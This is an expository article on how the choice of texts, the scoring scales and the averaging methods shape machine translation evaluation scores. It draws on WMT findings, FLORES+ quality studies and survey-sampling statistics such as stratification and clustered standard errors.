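# Building representative test sets for machine translation: how difficulty, domain and authenticity change average scores

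## What a translation test set is and how its average score is made

Machine translation is the use of a computer program to translate text from one human language into another. The programs, which researchers call systems, are now mostly large language models. People who compare systems usually start with the average score that each one gets on the same test set. A test set is a fixed collection of source texts. Many test sets also include a reference for each text, which is a human translation that a person or a program can compare with a system's output. Each segment gets its own score. A segment is a sentence in older test sets and a paragraph or more in recent ones.

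### One segment, from source to score

The sentence "I've entered the burrata dimension" sounds like a social media post, and WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, collects many such posts. WMT runs a shared task, a competition in which research groups and companies translate the same new texts. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers scraped public posts from the social network Mastodon, removed spam and likely bots, and picked the threads by hand. Translation agencies then wrote the reference translations, while the competing systems translated the same threads.

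In Error Span Annotation (ESA), which WMT has since adopted for most languages, a bilingual annotator marks each faulty stretch of a translation as a minor error (bad grammar or style, say) or a major one (a changed meaning), then scores the whole segment from 0 to 100. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the method with one system's German translation of the burrata sentence, "ich habe die Burrata-Dimension eingegeben", which means that the writer typed the dimension in, like a password. The annotator marked both the verb and its auxiliary, because the right verb would need *bin* instead of *habe*, and gave the segment 70. A sentence about transplanting collards, kale and chard got 17 after a system translated the collards as cabbages and the chard as lard.

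Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is the older and more expensive method. The annotator also sorts each error into a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, but gives no overall score. Instead, a formula computes the score from the errors. In its simplest form, it subtracts 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one, so a flawless segment gets 0. The burrata sentence, with its two marks, would get −2 if both were minor and −10 if both were major, though the system made only one mistake. The score also depends on length, so a text that gets −10 for two major errors would get −20 if it were printed twice.

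MQM became the standard for careful work after *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) applied it to more than 100,000 segments in two language pairs. Professional translators marked the errors with the whole document in view, and ratings by untrained crowd workers correlated poorly with theirs. But trained MQM annotators can cost twice as much as ordinary translators or bilingual speakers, and they work slowly. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that annotating a segment with MQM can cost up to about ten times as much as giving it only an overall score. In their English–German trial, ESA ranked systems about as well as a fresh round of MQM.

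Even ESA takes a lot of time. For English–Italian alone, WMT's annotators made 7,740 judgements in 2025 at about 100 seconds each, which comes to some 216 hours. Developers therefore lean on automatic metrics, programs that score a translation in seconds. There are three main types:

- Overlap metrics, such as BLEU and chrF, count the strings of words or characters that a translation shares with the reference. A good translation in different words loses points.
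- Trained metrics, such as COMET and MetricX, are neural models that learned from human ratings to predict what a person would give. Some of them, CometKiwi for example, need no reference and look only at the source and the translation.
- LLM judges are general-purpose language models with a prompt that asks for a score. The prompt GEMBA-ESA asks for a judgement in the manner of an ESA annotator.

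In 2025, WMT used a combination of trained metrics and LLM judges to decide which systems went on to human evaluation. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, the organisers instead used chrF++, a variant of chrF, because nobody had established that the newer metrics work for those languages.

### Why 90 on one scale is not 90 on another

ESA has the scale that is easiest to interpret, particularly in its latest version. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes each band of scores by how much work the translation still needs. A text scoring from 85 to 100 conveys the meaning completely and needs little or no proofreading. A text scoring from 65 to 80 needs light proofreading, one from 45 to 60 needs substantial revision, and one below about 20 needs a new translation.

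The other scales don't match this one, and even MQM scores don't all use the same range. *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* (2025) used a public dataset in which Google's MQM annotations range from −25 to 0, while those from the translation company Unbabel go up to 100 and have no lower limit. On CometKiwi, the human references in one of WMT's 2025 experiments averaged 0.55. Reading that as 55 out of 100 on the ESA scale would wrongly suggest that professional translators produce text that needs heavy revision.

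Scores on one metric also cannot be converted into scores on another at a fixed rate. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared metrics with human judgements on 6,530 pairs of systems to find how large a lead on each metric has to be before people agree with the metric about which system is better. For people to agree four times out of five, a system needed a lead of 2.34 points on BLEU, 1.63 on chrF or 0.56 on the 2022 version of COMET. For them to agree nine times out of ten, it needed 3.05 on chrF or 0.94 on COMET. No lead on BLEU was large enough to reach that level, and rescaling BLEU scores to match COMET's would not make them more reliable.

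Human scores also depend on who gives them and how. When Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues tested ESA, two groups of annotators scored the same translations. The second group marked more than twice as many errors per segment (1.00 against 0.45) but gave a higher average score (84.5 against 81.8). Calculating scores from the error marks with the MQM formula reverses the order, with the second group at −2.2 and the first at −1.1. Screen layout also affects scores. In the *Contrastive ESA* experiment, on 97 English–Japanese segments, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 80.4 when annotators saw one translation at a time and 85.4 when they saw two side by side.

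Scores from people and LLM judges can differ even more. In 2025 WMT's annotators gave the Icelandic human reference 87.5, well above every system's score. Two LLM judges with an ESA-style prompt gave it 72.9 on average. The annotators scored only about half of the segments, so the texts were not exactly the same, but the more likely cause of the gap is one of the judges, Command A. Its developer had not optimised it for Icelandic, and it scored the reference 15 points below the other judge. These differences are a reason to compare averages only when they come from the same scale, the same kind of annotator and the same procedure.

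### From segment scores to one average

Once every segment has a score, somebody has to decide how to combine them. The micro-average adds up all the segment scores and divides by the number of segments, so that every segment counts equally. The macro-average first works out a separate average for each domain, a domain being a kind of text such as news or speech, and then averages those, so that every domain counts equally. Suppose a test set has eight social media posts and two speech transcripts, and two systems get these average scores:

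| | Social (8 segments) | Speech (2 segments) | Micro-average | Macro-average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 60 | 84 | 75 |
| System B | 84 | 76 | 82.4 | 80 |

System A wins on the micro-average and System B on the macro-average, with no change in a single translation.

WMT had this problem in 2024. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers balanced the English source texts by length, taking between 9,000 and 10,000 tokens (roughly, words) from each of four domains. But they made every Mastodon post, and sometimes every line of a post, a separate segment, while a whole speech clip made one segment. Social media ended up with 531 of the 997 segments and speech with 111. In a micro-average, social media would have counted almost five times as much as speech because its texts were split into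 shorter segments, so the organisers switched to the macro-average. The groups of statistically distinguishable systems were almost the same as in a test that ignored the imbalance. A year later the organisers cut the texts into segments of around 100 words, which gave each of the four main English domains between 62 and 94 segments, and went back to the micro-average.

Giving every domain equal weight is a choice, as is giving every segment equal weight. Whether equal domain weights are a good choice depends on the texts the score is meant to represent.

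### WMT and FLORES

One way to build test sets is to make new ones every year, as WMT does. It uses texts that are as recent as possible, to lower the chance that a system was trained on them. WMT's main competition began as a news translation task. By 2025 it compared 60 systems and covered news, social media, speech and fiction, plus school exercises and dialogues for some source languages.

FLORES, by contrast, is a single test set for as many languages as possible. Goyal, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation*, took 3,001 English sentences, about 21 words long on average, from 842 articles. A third came from Wikinews, a third from the children's books of Wikijunior and a third from the travel guide Wikivoyage. Professional translators translated the sentences into 101 languages. The set has since become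 FLORES+, which now covers more than 200 languages. Dale, Burchell and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task*, describe it as an open dataset that outside contributors extend and revise.

The FLORES and WMT test sets are largely convenience samples, meaning that their makers chose texts they could easily obtain, license or have translated in bulk. They had good reason to, since a test set can be published only if its texts can legally be published. The FLORES team cited the permissive licence of the Wikimedia sites, and WMT uses only material that is in the public domain or under an open licence. In 2025, WMT's English fiction consisted of two chapters of one amateur story from the website Archive of Our Own, and its speech came from YouTube videos under Creative Commons licences. These terms exclude most contemporary novels and nearly everything that companies write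 internally.

Translators also cost money. WMT depends on sponsors, a different one for each language pair in 2025, and aims for about 9,000 words per domain. For 2026, WMT (2026) encouraged translators to correct machine output instead of starting from nothing, and announced that many language pairs would have no reference. Correcting machine output may also affect how human translations score. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, had an LLM judge rank the year's entries. Human translations made by correcting machine output had an average rank of 1.3, compared with 13.3 for those written from scratch. The corrected versions may have been more polished, or the judge may rank translations higher when they stay close to the structure of the source, as machine output tends to. Kim, Park and Kim had no human scores for the same texts,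 so they could not tell which explanation was right.

WMT's organisers list medicine, patents and law as possible test domains but leave them out because they want texts that annotators without expert knowledge can judge. A company that translates contracts will therefore find nothing like them in the main test set.

FLORES translates one set of English sentences into every language, mainly so that all the languages have the same sentences. Collecting separate texts for thousands of language pairs was not feasible, partly because very few professional translators read both, say, Vietnamese and Thai, or Spanish and Aymara. With a shared set, a single translation into each language is enough to test all 10,100 translation directions. The drawback is that every source text in a language other than English is itself a translation, so it contains translationese, the features that distinguish translated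 text from text originally written in that language. Goyal and colleagues acknowledged this and guessed that it would matter little while systems still made severe mistakes in these languages. That guess was reasonable in 2021 but becomes less safe as systems improve.

So an average score reflects licences, budgets and the patience of annotators, as well as the system itself. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) compares a new translation model from the company Cohere with its competitors. Fourteen systems have scores on both WMT's 2026 test set and WMT24++, an extension of the 2024 set to many more languages. Google Translate comes third of the fourteen on WMT24++, with 80.8, and last on the 2026 set, with 68.2. The choice of texts may not explain the whole difference, because the first score comes from a trained metric and the second from an LLM judge. WMT had also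 planned to attach instructions about tone, glossaries and file formats to the 2026 texts, which a conventional translation service may not be able to follow. Still, a customer who saw only one of the two results would form a very different opinion of the service than one who saw only the other. The results leave open how much of an average score is due to the system and how much to the choice of texts.

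## Deciding which texts the score should speak for

Google Translate scored 80.8 on one set of texts and 68.2 on another, but nobody chose either set to resemble what the service's customers translate. To decide which score matters to them, customers first have to define a target population, meaning all the texts the score is supposed to describe. For a hospital, this might be next year's discharge letters, and for a translation app, everything its users type in. A test set is representative if it has the same mix of texts as the target population, or if the scores are weighted to restore that mix.

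### Three purposes that need different samples

A developer who wants to know how good a translation the typical user gets needs a random sample of the target population, including the easy texts. If nine requests in ten are simple, about nine in ten test segments should be simple too, even though annotators will then spend most of their time checking sentences that good systems translate well.

Ranking strong systems calls for a different choice of texts, because texts that every system translates well cost as much to score as any others but do little to separate the systems. As Kocmi and colleagues describe in the 2025 findings, WMT's organisers therefore narrowed down that year's texts twice. They first kept the news, speech and social media documents that a model predicted would be hardest to translate. For human scoring, they then kept the half of the test set on which the systems' translations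 differed most. This is a sensible way to spend a ranking budget, because dropping texts on which two systems score exactly the same cannot change which is ahead. But it can also remove small, consistent differences on easy texts, which matter to users who translate little else. WMT's stated primary goal for 2026 is to test performance across a wide range of languages, domains, genres and modalities, which differs from measuring typical use.

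Finding failures requires texts that may be very rare in the target population. If a system reverses the meaning of one segment in a thousand, a random sample of 300 segments has a 74% chance of containing none of these errors, and a developer would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance of catching at least one. People who look for failures therefore write or collect examples of a suspected problem. Researchers call such a collection a test suite or challenge set. In 2025, outside groups contributed six to WMT, with 72,449 segments across all language pairs. These collections show what can go wrong but not how often it does. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), whose Last Translation Benchmark gathers examples on which leading systems fail, state that it is not meant to estimate the quality a typical user gets.

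One unweighted average can't reflect the texts people usually translate, separate strong systems and reveal rare failures all at once. Easy texts dominate a random sample, so strong systems get similar scores. On a 100-point scale, a disastrous error on one segment in a thousand lowers the average by at most 0.1. Removing the easy texts makes differences and failures easier to see, but the average then describes texts that most users seldom translate.

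### How the mix of texts changes the average

A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Divide the target population into kinds of text, numbered k = 1, 2 and so on. Let pₖ be the share of kind k in the population, wₖ its share in the test set, and mₖ the system's average score on texts of that kind. The population average is the sum of all the pₖmₖ. The test-set average is, apart from chance, the sum of all the wₖmₖ. Subtracting the first from the second gives the bias:

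bias = Σ (wₖ − pₖ) mₖ

Both sets of shares add up to 1, so raising every mₖ by the same number of points leaves the bias unchanged. The scores affect the bias only through the gaps between kinds of text. Any mix therefore gives the right average for a system that scores the same on everything, but the average can be very misleading if a system is excellent on some texts and poor on others.

Here is a constructed example with two systems and two kinds of text:

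| | Easy text | Hard text | Average at 90% easy | Average at 60% easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95 | 70 | 92.5 | 85.0 |
| System B | 93 | 80 | 91.7 | 87.8 |

Raising the share of hard text from 10% to 40% lowers System A's average score by 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 points and System B's by only 0.3 × 13 = 3.9, so A goes from leading by 0.8 points to trailing by 2.8. B overtakes A once hard text exceeds one sixth of the test set. For a service whose users send 90% easy text, a larger test set would not correct this error. With 100,000 segments in the 60/40 mix, System A's score would still be 7.5 points too low.

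Such reversals also occur in real results. In WMT's 2025 evaluation of English–Chinese, a different system came first in each of the four domains: GPT-4.1 in fiction (98.3), Algharb in news (87.7), Shy-hunyuan-MT in social media (92.4) and Gemini 2.5 Pro in speech (83.7). On the official micro-average, Kocmi and colleagues put Algharb first with 88.4, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 84. By these figures, a publisher of novels and a company that subtitles videos would each have reason to prefer a system other than the official winner. The ranking of two systems stays the same for every mix of texts only if one of them leads on every kind of text.

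### Sampling each kind separately

The usual remedy is stratified sampling. The developer divides the target population into kinds of text, called strata, and draws texts at random within each. The developer then averages the scores within each stratum, multiplies each average by that stratum's share of the population and adds up the results. This amounts to weighting each segment of kind k by pₖ/wₖ. In the constructed example, each easy segment in the 60/40 test set would get a weight of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and each hard one 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The averages then return to 92.5 and 91.7.

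With these weights, the test set no longer needs the same proportions as the population. The proportions affect only the precision of the result, which the standard error measures. The standard error is, roughly, how far the average would typically move if someone drew a new test set in the same way. For a simple random sample, it is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of segments. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting it with every benchmark score. The average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. For a stratified sample with the weights above, the formula becomes:

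standard error = √( Σ pₖ² sₖ² / nₖ )

Here sₖ is the standard deviation of the scores within kind k, and nₖ is the number of segments of that kind. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 10 on easy text and 25 on hard text, that 90% of the population is easy, and that the budget covers 200 segments:

| Easy segments | Hard segments | Standard error, whole population | Standard error, hard text alone |
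|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 20 | 0.87 | 5.6 |
| 120 | 80 | 0.87 | 2.8 |
| 40 | 160 | 1.44 | 2.0 |

Raising the number of hard segments from 20 to 80 does not reduce overall precision, and it halves the uncertainty about hard text. Raising it to 160 makes the overall estimate less precise, because only 40 segments are left to represent nine tenths of the population. One test set can therefore be used both to estimate typical quality and to compare systems on hard text, provided that the developer reports the weighted average and the separate averages.

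System A's lead of 0.8 points would still be too small to trust with 200 segments. When two systems translate the same texts, Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the differences between their scores on each text. This standard error is usually smaller than one calculated from the two averages separately, because the same texts tend to be difficult for both systems. If both averages have a standard error of 0.87 and their sampling errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.87 instead of 1.23, which is still larger than the lead.

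Standard errors measure only the uncertainty from random sampling, not whether the weights are right or whether the texts within a stratum are typical of it. For the English news texts of 2025, WMT's organisers used only opinion pieces, because these tend to have a more complex style than plain reports. Giving them the weight that news has in a newspaper's archive would produce a score for an archive whose news was all opinion pieces.

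Weights can also restore a mix of texts that is unrelated to what users translate. In their report on Cohere's translation model, Kocmi and colleagues weight each document's score on WMT's 2026 test set by the number of segments in the document, as the test set's creators recommend. This prevents a two-paragraph document from counting as much as a long one, but the score still reflects the test set's mix of texts.

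### Why segments from one document count for less

The formulas so far assume that the segments are independent draws. Segments from one document are not, since they share an author, a subject and a vocabulary. A system that mistranslates a character's name on the first page of a story may repeat the error in forty segments.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. For every pair of test items from the same group, the formula multiplies one item's difference from the overall average by the other's. If items in a group tend to score on the same side of the average, most of these products are positive, and adding them increases the standard error. For an Anthropic model on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51, so the size of the correction is hard to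 guess in advance.

A simpler formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, which *GYROval* (2026) cites in a discussion of how to analyse language model tests, helps at the planning stage. The design effect is 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1), where n̄ is the average number of segments per document and ρ is the correlation between the scores of segments from the same document. Dividing the number of segments by the design effect gives the number of independent segments that would be equally informative. The table applies this to the four main English domains of WMT's 2025 test set, with a value of 0.1 for ρ chosen purely for illustration:

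| Domain | Segments | Documents | Equivalent independent segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 85 | 2 | 17 |
| Social media | 91 | 9 | 48 |
| News | 94 | 14 | 60 |
| Speech | 62 | 62 | 62 |

Speech has the fewest segments but provides the most information. The figure for fiction is still too high, because both documents are chapters of the same story. In English–Czech, Algharb scored 50.7 on that story and between 81.4 and 85.1 on each of the other four domains. One story is not enough to tell whether Algharb is bad at translating fiction or only had trouble with this text. A clustered standard error would not settle the question either, because such estimates tend to be too low with fewer than about 50 groups, a threshold that *GYROval* takes from the econometric literature.

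Taking fewer segments from more documents makes better use of the same budget. For an English–Russian experiment with WMT's 2024 texts, *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) used at most nine paragraphs from each news, fiction or social media document, and the single segment of each speech document. The limit was meant to balance the domains, but it also saves annotators from scoring later paragraphs of a long story that would add little to what the first nine showed.

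### Why a set of only hard texts cannot be reweighted

Reweighting works when every text in the target population had some chance of entering the test set. A text that had one chance in ten gets a weight of 10, because it represents ten texts like itself. If a developer keeps only the hardest texts, reweighting can't correct the average, because the test set contains no easy texts to give more weight.

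Suppose the developer in the constructed example scores System A only on the hardest tenth of the population and gets 70. The population average is then 0.1 × 70 plus 0.9 times the unknown average score on the other texts, which could be anything from 0 to 100, so the population average lies between 7 and 97. Assuming that easier texts score at least as high as hard ones narrows the range to between 70 and 97, which is still too wide to help a customer much.

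The same problem affects comparisons between domains. In 2025 WMT's organisers discarded 90% of the speech documents they had sampled, then about two thirds of the rest after checking them by hand. They did not select the fiction by difficulty, because they had too few stories. For most language pairs, the best score was higher on fiction than on speech. Kocmi and colleagues say the fiction scores may be high partly because the stories weren't selected by difficulty, and the speech scores are probably low partly because the automatic transcripts contained errors. These results therefore can't show whether ordinary fiction is easier to translate than ordinary speech.

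The simplest solution is to set aside a random sample of the original pool before selecting the hard texts. The average score on the random sample estimates typical quality, and the hard set helps distinguish between systems. If the developer records the difficulty cut-off, both sets can be used to estimate typical quality. When the hard set is drawn at random from the most difficult tenth of the pool, its average can represent that tenth, and the texts below the cut-off in the random sample can represent the other nine tenths. Picking the hard texts by hand would bring the bias back.

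Another solution is to give every text a known chance of selection, with a higher chance for those that look hard. From a pool of 9,000 easy and 1,000 hard texts, a developer might draw one easy text in 75 and two hard texts in 25, which yields 120 easy and 80 hard ones. The weights are then 75 and 12.5, and System A's average comes to 92.5, as it should. If a text that looked easy turns out to be hard, its weight is still correct, because the weight depends only on the text's chance of selection. Such mistakes do reduce precision, since one bad translation with a weight of 75 moves the average six times as much as one with a weight of 12.5.

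### What people actually translate

To use these weights, a developer needs to know the shares pₖ, but there is little public evidence about them. The most detailed evidence is in *Low-resource Machine Translation*, where Merx, Correia and colleagues (2024) analysed 100,000 requests to tetun.org, a volunteer-run service for Tetun, the most widely spoken language of Timor-Leste. They describe their work as the first large-scale analysis of how people use machine translation in practice.

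Educational and research material made up 55.9% of what users translated, and news 10.2%. The largest available collection of Tetun texts, mostly from the web, was 7.5% educational material and 61.2% news. Requests peaked on the evenings before school days and fell during the holidays, so many of the users were probably students doing homework. Suppose a system scores 90 on news and 75 on everything else. A test set drawn at random from the web collection would then overstate the system's average score on these users' texts by almost 8 points (the 0.51 difference in the share of news × 15).

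Merx and colleagues advise against measuring quality on domains that are over-represented in the available texts, such as news and religion. This is good advice for a developer who would otherwise test only on those domains. But people do translate some news, and a developer who knows how much of what people translate comes from each domain can keep news in the test set with a weight of about a tenth.

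The shares also depend on whether one counts requests or words. Half of the requests to tetun.org had at most 8 words, while over 12% had at least 95, so the long requests contained at least 2.8 times as many words as the shorter half. Merx and colleagues weighted their figures by words, which makes people who translate whole pages count for more than people who look up a phrase. A developer who wants to know how often users are satisfied might count requests instead, and the test set would then contain many very short texts.

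There are other reasons for caution. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, sorted the requests into categories, and its labels agreed only moderately with one researcher's on a sample of 100. Users may also have avoided the service for texts it translated badly, in which case the logs understate the demand for those translations. The mix of topics also varied with the direction of translation. Science and research was the most common topic in translations into Tetun, while nearly half of the text translated from Tetun was about daily life.

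Use also differed by translation direction for the Baltic–Ukrainian systems that the company Tilde put online for refugees in March 2022. *From Zero to Production* (2022) reports that people translating from Ukrainian into Lithuanian almost always used the public website, whereas nearly all the traffic in the other direction came through a widget for translating web pages. In Latvia, the main users were translators and public officials who corrected the output. The developers could only guess that individuals were translating snippets of news and social media.

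The largest services have published much less about what they translate. *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026) reports that Google translates about a trillion words a month for more than a billion users, an average of up to about 1,000 words each. The most common language pair is English to Spanish, and the most common phrase is "Thank you". That phrase could still be a tiny share of the total, and Yao gives no breakdown by domain, length or difficulty.

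*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations by topic and found that about 4.5% of messages asked for a translation. Translation is a single category, so this figure doesn't show what kinds of text people want translated. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a news summary of the study, the sample covered 1.58 million messages from adults on consumer plans. It therefore leaves out business subscriptions and much of what companies translate.

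Developers can get some real requests from public collections of chatbot conversations. *Lost in Translation* (2026) sorted the prompts in two such collections, WildChat and ShareLM, into the same categories as the ChatGPT study, including translation. Translation services are another source. When WMT's organisers could not find enough Czech social media posts in 2025, they used messages that users of Charles Translator had agreed to share, and replaced the personal details. In both cases, people who share their texts may translate different things from people who don't.

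Even without logs, a developer can work out how much the unknown domain shares matter. In WMT's English–Egyptian Arabic evaluation, GPT-4.1 scored 77.0 overall and Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.6. Gemini led by 4.6 to 8 points in fiction, social media and speech, but scored 0.9 on news, where GPT-4.1 scored 74.7. Gemini had probably translated the news into Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, a mistake the organisers saw in several systems. If the other three domains have equal shares, Gemini scores higher overall whenever news makes up less than about 8% of the texts. A newspaper could therefore choose GPT-4.1, and a film subtitling company Gemini, without knowing their exact shares. A general-purpose service would have to check its logs first, because its share of news could well be close to 8%, as it was on tetun.org.

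## Using a ready-made benchmark: the case of FLORES+

A developer who knows which texts matter may still lack the money or the translators to build a test set from them. For many smaller languages, the main ready-made alternative is FLORES+. Whether a FLORES+ score also holds for other texts depends on how its makers chose the sentences, how good the translations are, and whether the systems were trained on the test data.

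### Building FLORES

Goyal and colleagues picked Wikimedia articles at random, then chose a passage from each by hand, usually three to five consecutive sentences long. A third of the passages came from the beginning of an article, a third from the middle and a third from the end. A third of the 3,001 sentences come from the travel guide Wikivoyage, but the team labelled just over half (1,529) as travel and only 67 as health.

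Translation agencies translated the sentences under guidelines that forbade machine translation. Some translators used it anyway, so a program compared each translation with the output of commercial engines and flagged close matches. If more than 10% of a language's sentences looked copied, the agency had to translate again. A different agency then reviewed a 20% sample, according to *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues, 2024). Its reviewers scored each language from 0 to 100 based on the number and severity of errors, and a language needed at least 90 to be included. The team sent 45 languages back for re-translation, up to three times, and dropped several that never reached the threshold. FLORES-200, which doubled the number of languages a year later, kept the threshold and added a step in which translators and reviewers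 agreed on language standards before they began.

The larger set allows tests in about 40,000 translation directions. Before FLORES, public test sets with many languages mostly contained religious texts, material about COVID-19, or sentence pairs that a program had matched. Goyal and colleagues used their own set to measure how far translation lagged in smaller languages. On a variant of BLEU, one multilingual model averaged 27.3 when translating between the languages with the most training data, and 1.6 between those with the least.

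### Fifty sentences in four languages

In *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested whether the translations are as good as the threshold suggests. They had native speakers re-check the first 50 sentences of the development set, the part of FLORES+ that developers use to tune their systems, in four languages: Asante Twi, from Ghana; Japanese; Jinghpaw, from northern Myanmar; and South Azerbaijani, which uses the Perso-Arabic script. One speaker checked each language.

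| Language | Correct sentences (of 50) | Sentences with critical errors | Quality score per sentence | Quality score per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76 | 83 |
| Asante Twi | 27 | 0 | 70 | 94 |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 1 | 64 | 86 |
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 13 | 40 | 71 |

Goyal and colleagues had not published the formula behind their 90%, so Taguchi and colleagues used two of their own. The score per sentence gives three points for a correct sentence, two for a minor error, one for a major error and none for a critical one, then takes the total as a percentage of the maximum. This formula is strict, since a set with one minor error in every sentence would get only 67, and a score of 90 requires at least 35 of the 50 sentences to be flawless. The score per word is more lenient. It gives 1, 5 or 10 penalty points per error, depending on severity, and divides the total by the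 number of words, so a text with one minor error in every ten words still gets 90. Jinghpaw falls far short of 90 on both scores, although neither can show that the original reviewers miscounted.

Some of the Jinghpaw errors clearly change the meaning of the source. In one English sentence, police ask protesters to move back onto the pavement, because the right to protest has to be balanced against the traffic building up. In the Jinghpaw version, the police tell people to move sideways and to organise the houses that are blocking the way.

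The evidence for the other languages is weaker. In South Azerbaijani, 29 of the 38 faulty sentences had spelling errors, but the annotator mainly complained about a missing invisible character that keeps two letters apart, and writers differ in how they handle it. The published counts for Japanese are inconsistent, with untranslated text in 25 sentences but errors of any kind in only 16. Each language had only one annotator, so it is unknown how often a second would have agreed. The 50 consecutive sentences come from only about 14 articles, and the same translator may have translated all of them.

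The annotators also had trouble with the English sentences themselves. The Jinghpaw annotator knew of no widely accepted word for a goal in football, a net point in tennis or a pit stop in motor racing. Jinghpaw also has no native word for spring, because the region's climate doesn't have four seasons. The Asante Twi annotator did not know how to translate a sporting "season", and the Japanese annotator did not know what a co-driver was. Even a translator who knows South Azerbaijani well has to decide whether a racing car called Black Beauty keeps its English name.

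Sport accounts for only about 5% of FLORES, so the first 50 sentences may have contained more than their share of it. Still, the same sentence can test different things in different languages. A sentence about a pit stop tests whether a system produces the established term in languages that have one, but in Jinghpaw, which has none, it tests whether the system happens to produce the same paraphrase as the translator.

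### A ranking that reverses

Taguchi and colleagues then compared FLORES+ with other Jinghpaw texts. They took two sizes of NLLB, Meta's translation model for 200 languages, and trained each further on about 38,000 sentences from recorded folktales and accounts of local history. These are the BLEU scores for translation into English:

| Model | FLORES+ | Narratives | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-1.3B, original | 13.95 | 2.29 | 16.66 |
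| NLLB-1.3B, trained on narratives | 5.48 | 12.95 | 18.09 |
| NLLB-600M, original | 12.77 | 2.32 | 17.35 |
| NLLB-600M, trained on narratives | 5.91 | 12.58 | 22.41 |

BLEU scores from different test sets are not comparable, because they depend on sentence length, vocabulary and how freely the translator worked. The scores of 13.95 and 2.29 therefore don't mean that the original model translates FLORES+ sentences six times as well as folktales. Taguchi and colleagues nevertheless compare scores across the test sets and conclude that the original models perform much worse on both narratives and dialogue. Their figures contradict this for dialogue, where both original models score higher than on FLORES+.

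Comparing models on the same test set is sound, and here their ranking reverses from one test set to another. The original NLLB-1.3B leads by more than 8 points on FLORES+, while the retrained version leads by more than 10 on narratives. This is partly expected, since training on folktales helps a model translate folktales and can make it worse at other text. The dialogues are more informative because the retrained models had not trained on dialogue either, yet they still scored higher than the originals, by 1.4 points for the larger model and 5.1 for the smaller. However, there are only 222 dialogue sentences, and the same linguist, a co-author of the paper, compiled both the narratives and the dialogues. The retrained models may therefore have benefited from learning that person's spelling and translation habits.

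Faulty translations in FLORES+ may have contributed too. The annotator found information missing from 20 of the 50 Jinghpaw sentences. If a source text leaves out part of the English original, even a perfect translation of it will lose BLEU points when the original is used as the reference. FLORES+ scores are therefore a poor basis for choosing a system to translate Jinghpaw stories or conversation. But these results are no reason to prefer the retrained model for news.

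### Copying names

Taguchi and colleagues also argue that systems can gain points on FLORES+ just by copying names. To test this, they had the language model GPT-4o pick out the names in each English sentence. Each mock translation consisted of these names, then the word "dummy" repeated 50 times, which avoids BLEU's penalty for short output. These translations averaged 0.29 BLEU across the languages with Latin script, and the researchers present this as a sign that the benchmark is vulnerable.

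The software they used computes BLEU on a scale from 0 to 100, so 0.29 is close to zero. NLLB-1.3B's score from English into Jinghpaw, 10.97, is nearly 40 times as high. Even the 0.29 is partly an artefact of how the software handles zeros. BLEU multiplies the shares of matching single words, pairs, triples and quadruples, so the result should be zero if no quadruple matches, but the software replaces the zeros with small positive numbers. A 53-word sentence with three matching names and no two consecutive words right gets about 0.9.

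Names matter more as a source of errors. About two thirds of the development set's sentences contain at least one name, according to Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) in *Cultivar*. When they checked ten models' Chinese–English translations by hand, names caused more than half of all errors, although they had deliberately chosen sentences with at least two names. Translating a name correctly usually takes more than copying it, especially when the two languages use different scripts.

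### Corrections and new languages

Other native speakers have reviewed much more of FLORES+ than 50 sentences. Abdulmumin and colleagues went through the public data for four African languages and corrected these shares of the sentences:

| Language | Development set | Devtest |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 63.4% | 6.9% |
| isiZulu | 19.1% | 22.3% |
| Northern Sotho | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| Xitsonga | not reported | 8.2% |

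Many of the Hausa translations were incoherent, and some contained the same wrong words that Google Translate chose, so Abdulmumin and colleagues suspected that translators had used machine translation. The organisation name "Planned Parenthood", for example, had become "planned parents". The original check for copying would have missed machine output if someone had edited it enough.

The gap between the two Hausa columns is also a reason to be cautious about Jinghpaw. Taguchi and colleagues checked translations in the development set but calculated their BLEU scores on devtest, the part meant for testing, where the translations could be better or worse.

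In *Towards Afrocentric NLP for African Languages* (2022), a native speaker had already found misspellings and wrong tone marks in the Yorùbá text. Users have reported more basic faults. Abdulmumin and colleagues list complaints that the translations into Moroccan and three other varieties of Arabic are almost identical to Standard Arabic, and that some "Cantonese" translations are in Mandarin. On such data, a system that produces Standard Arabic or Mandarin can score higher than one that correctly translates into the requested variety.

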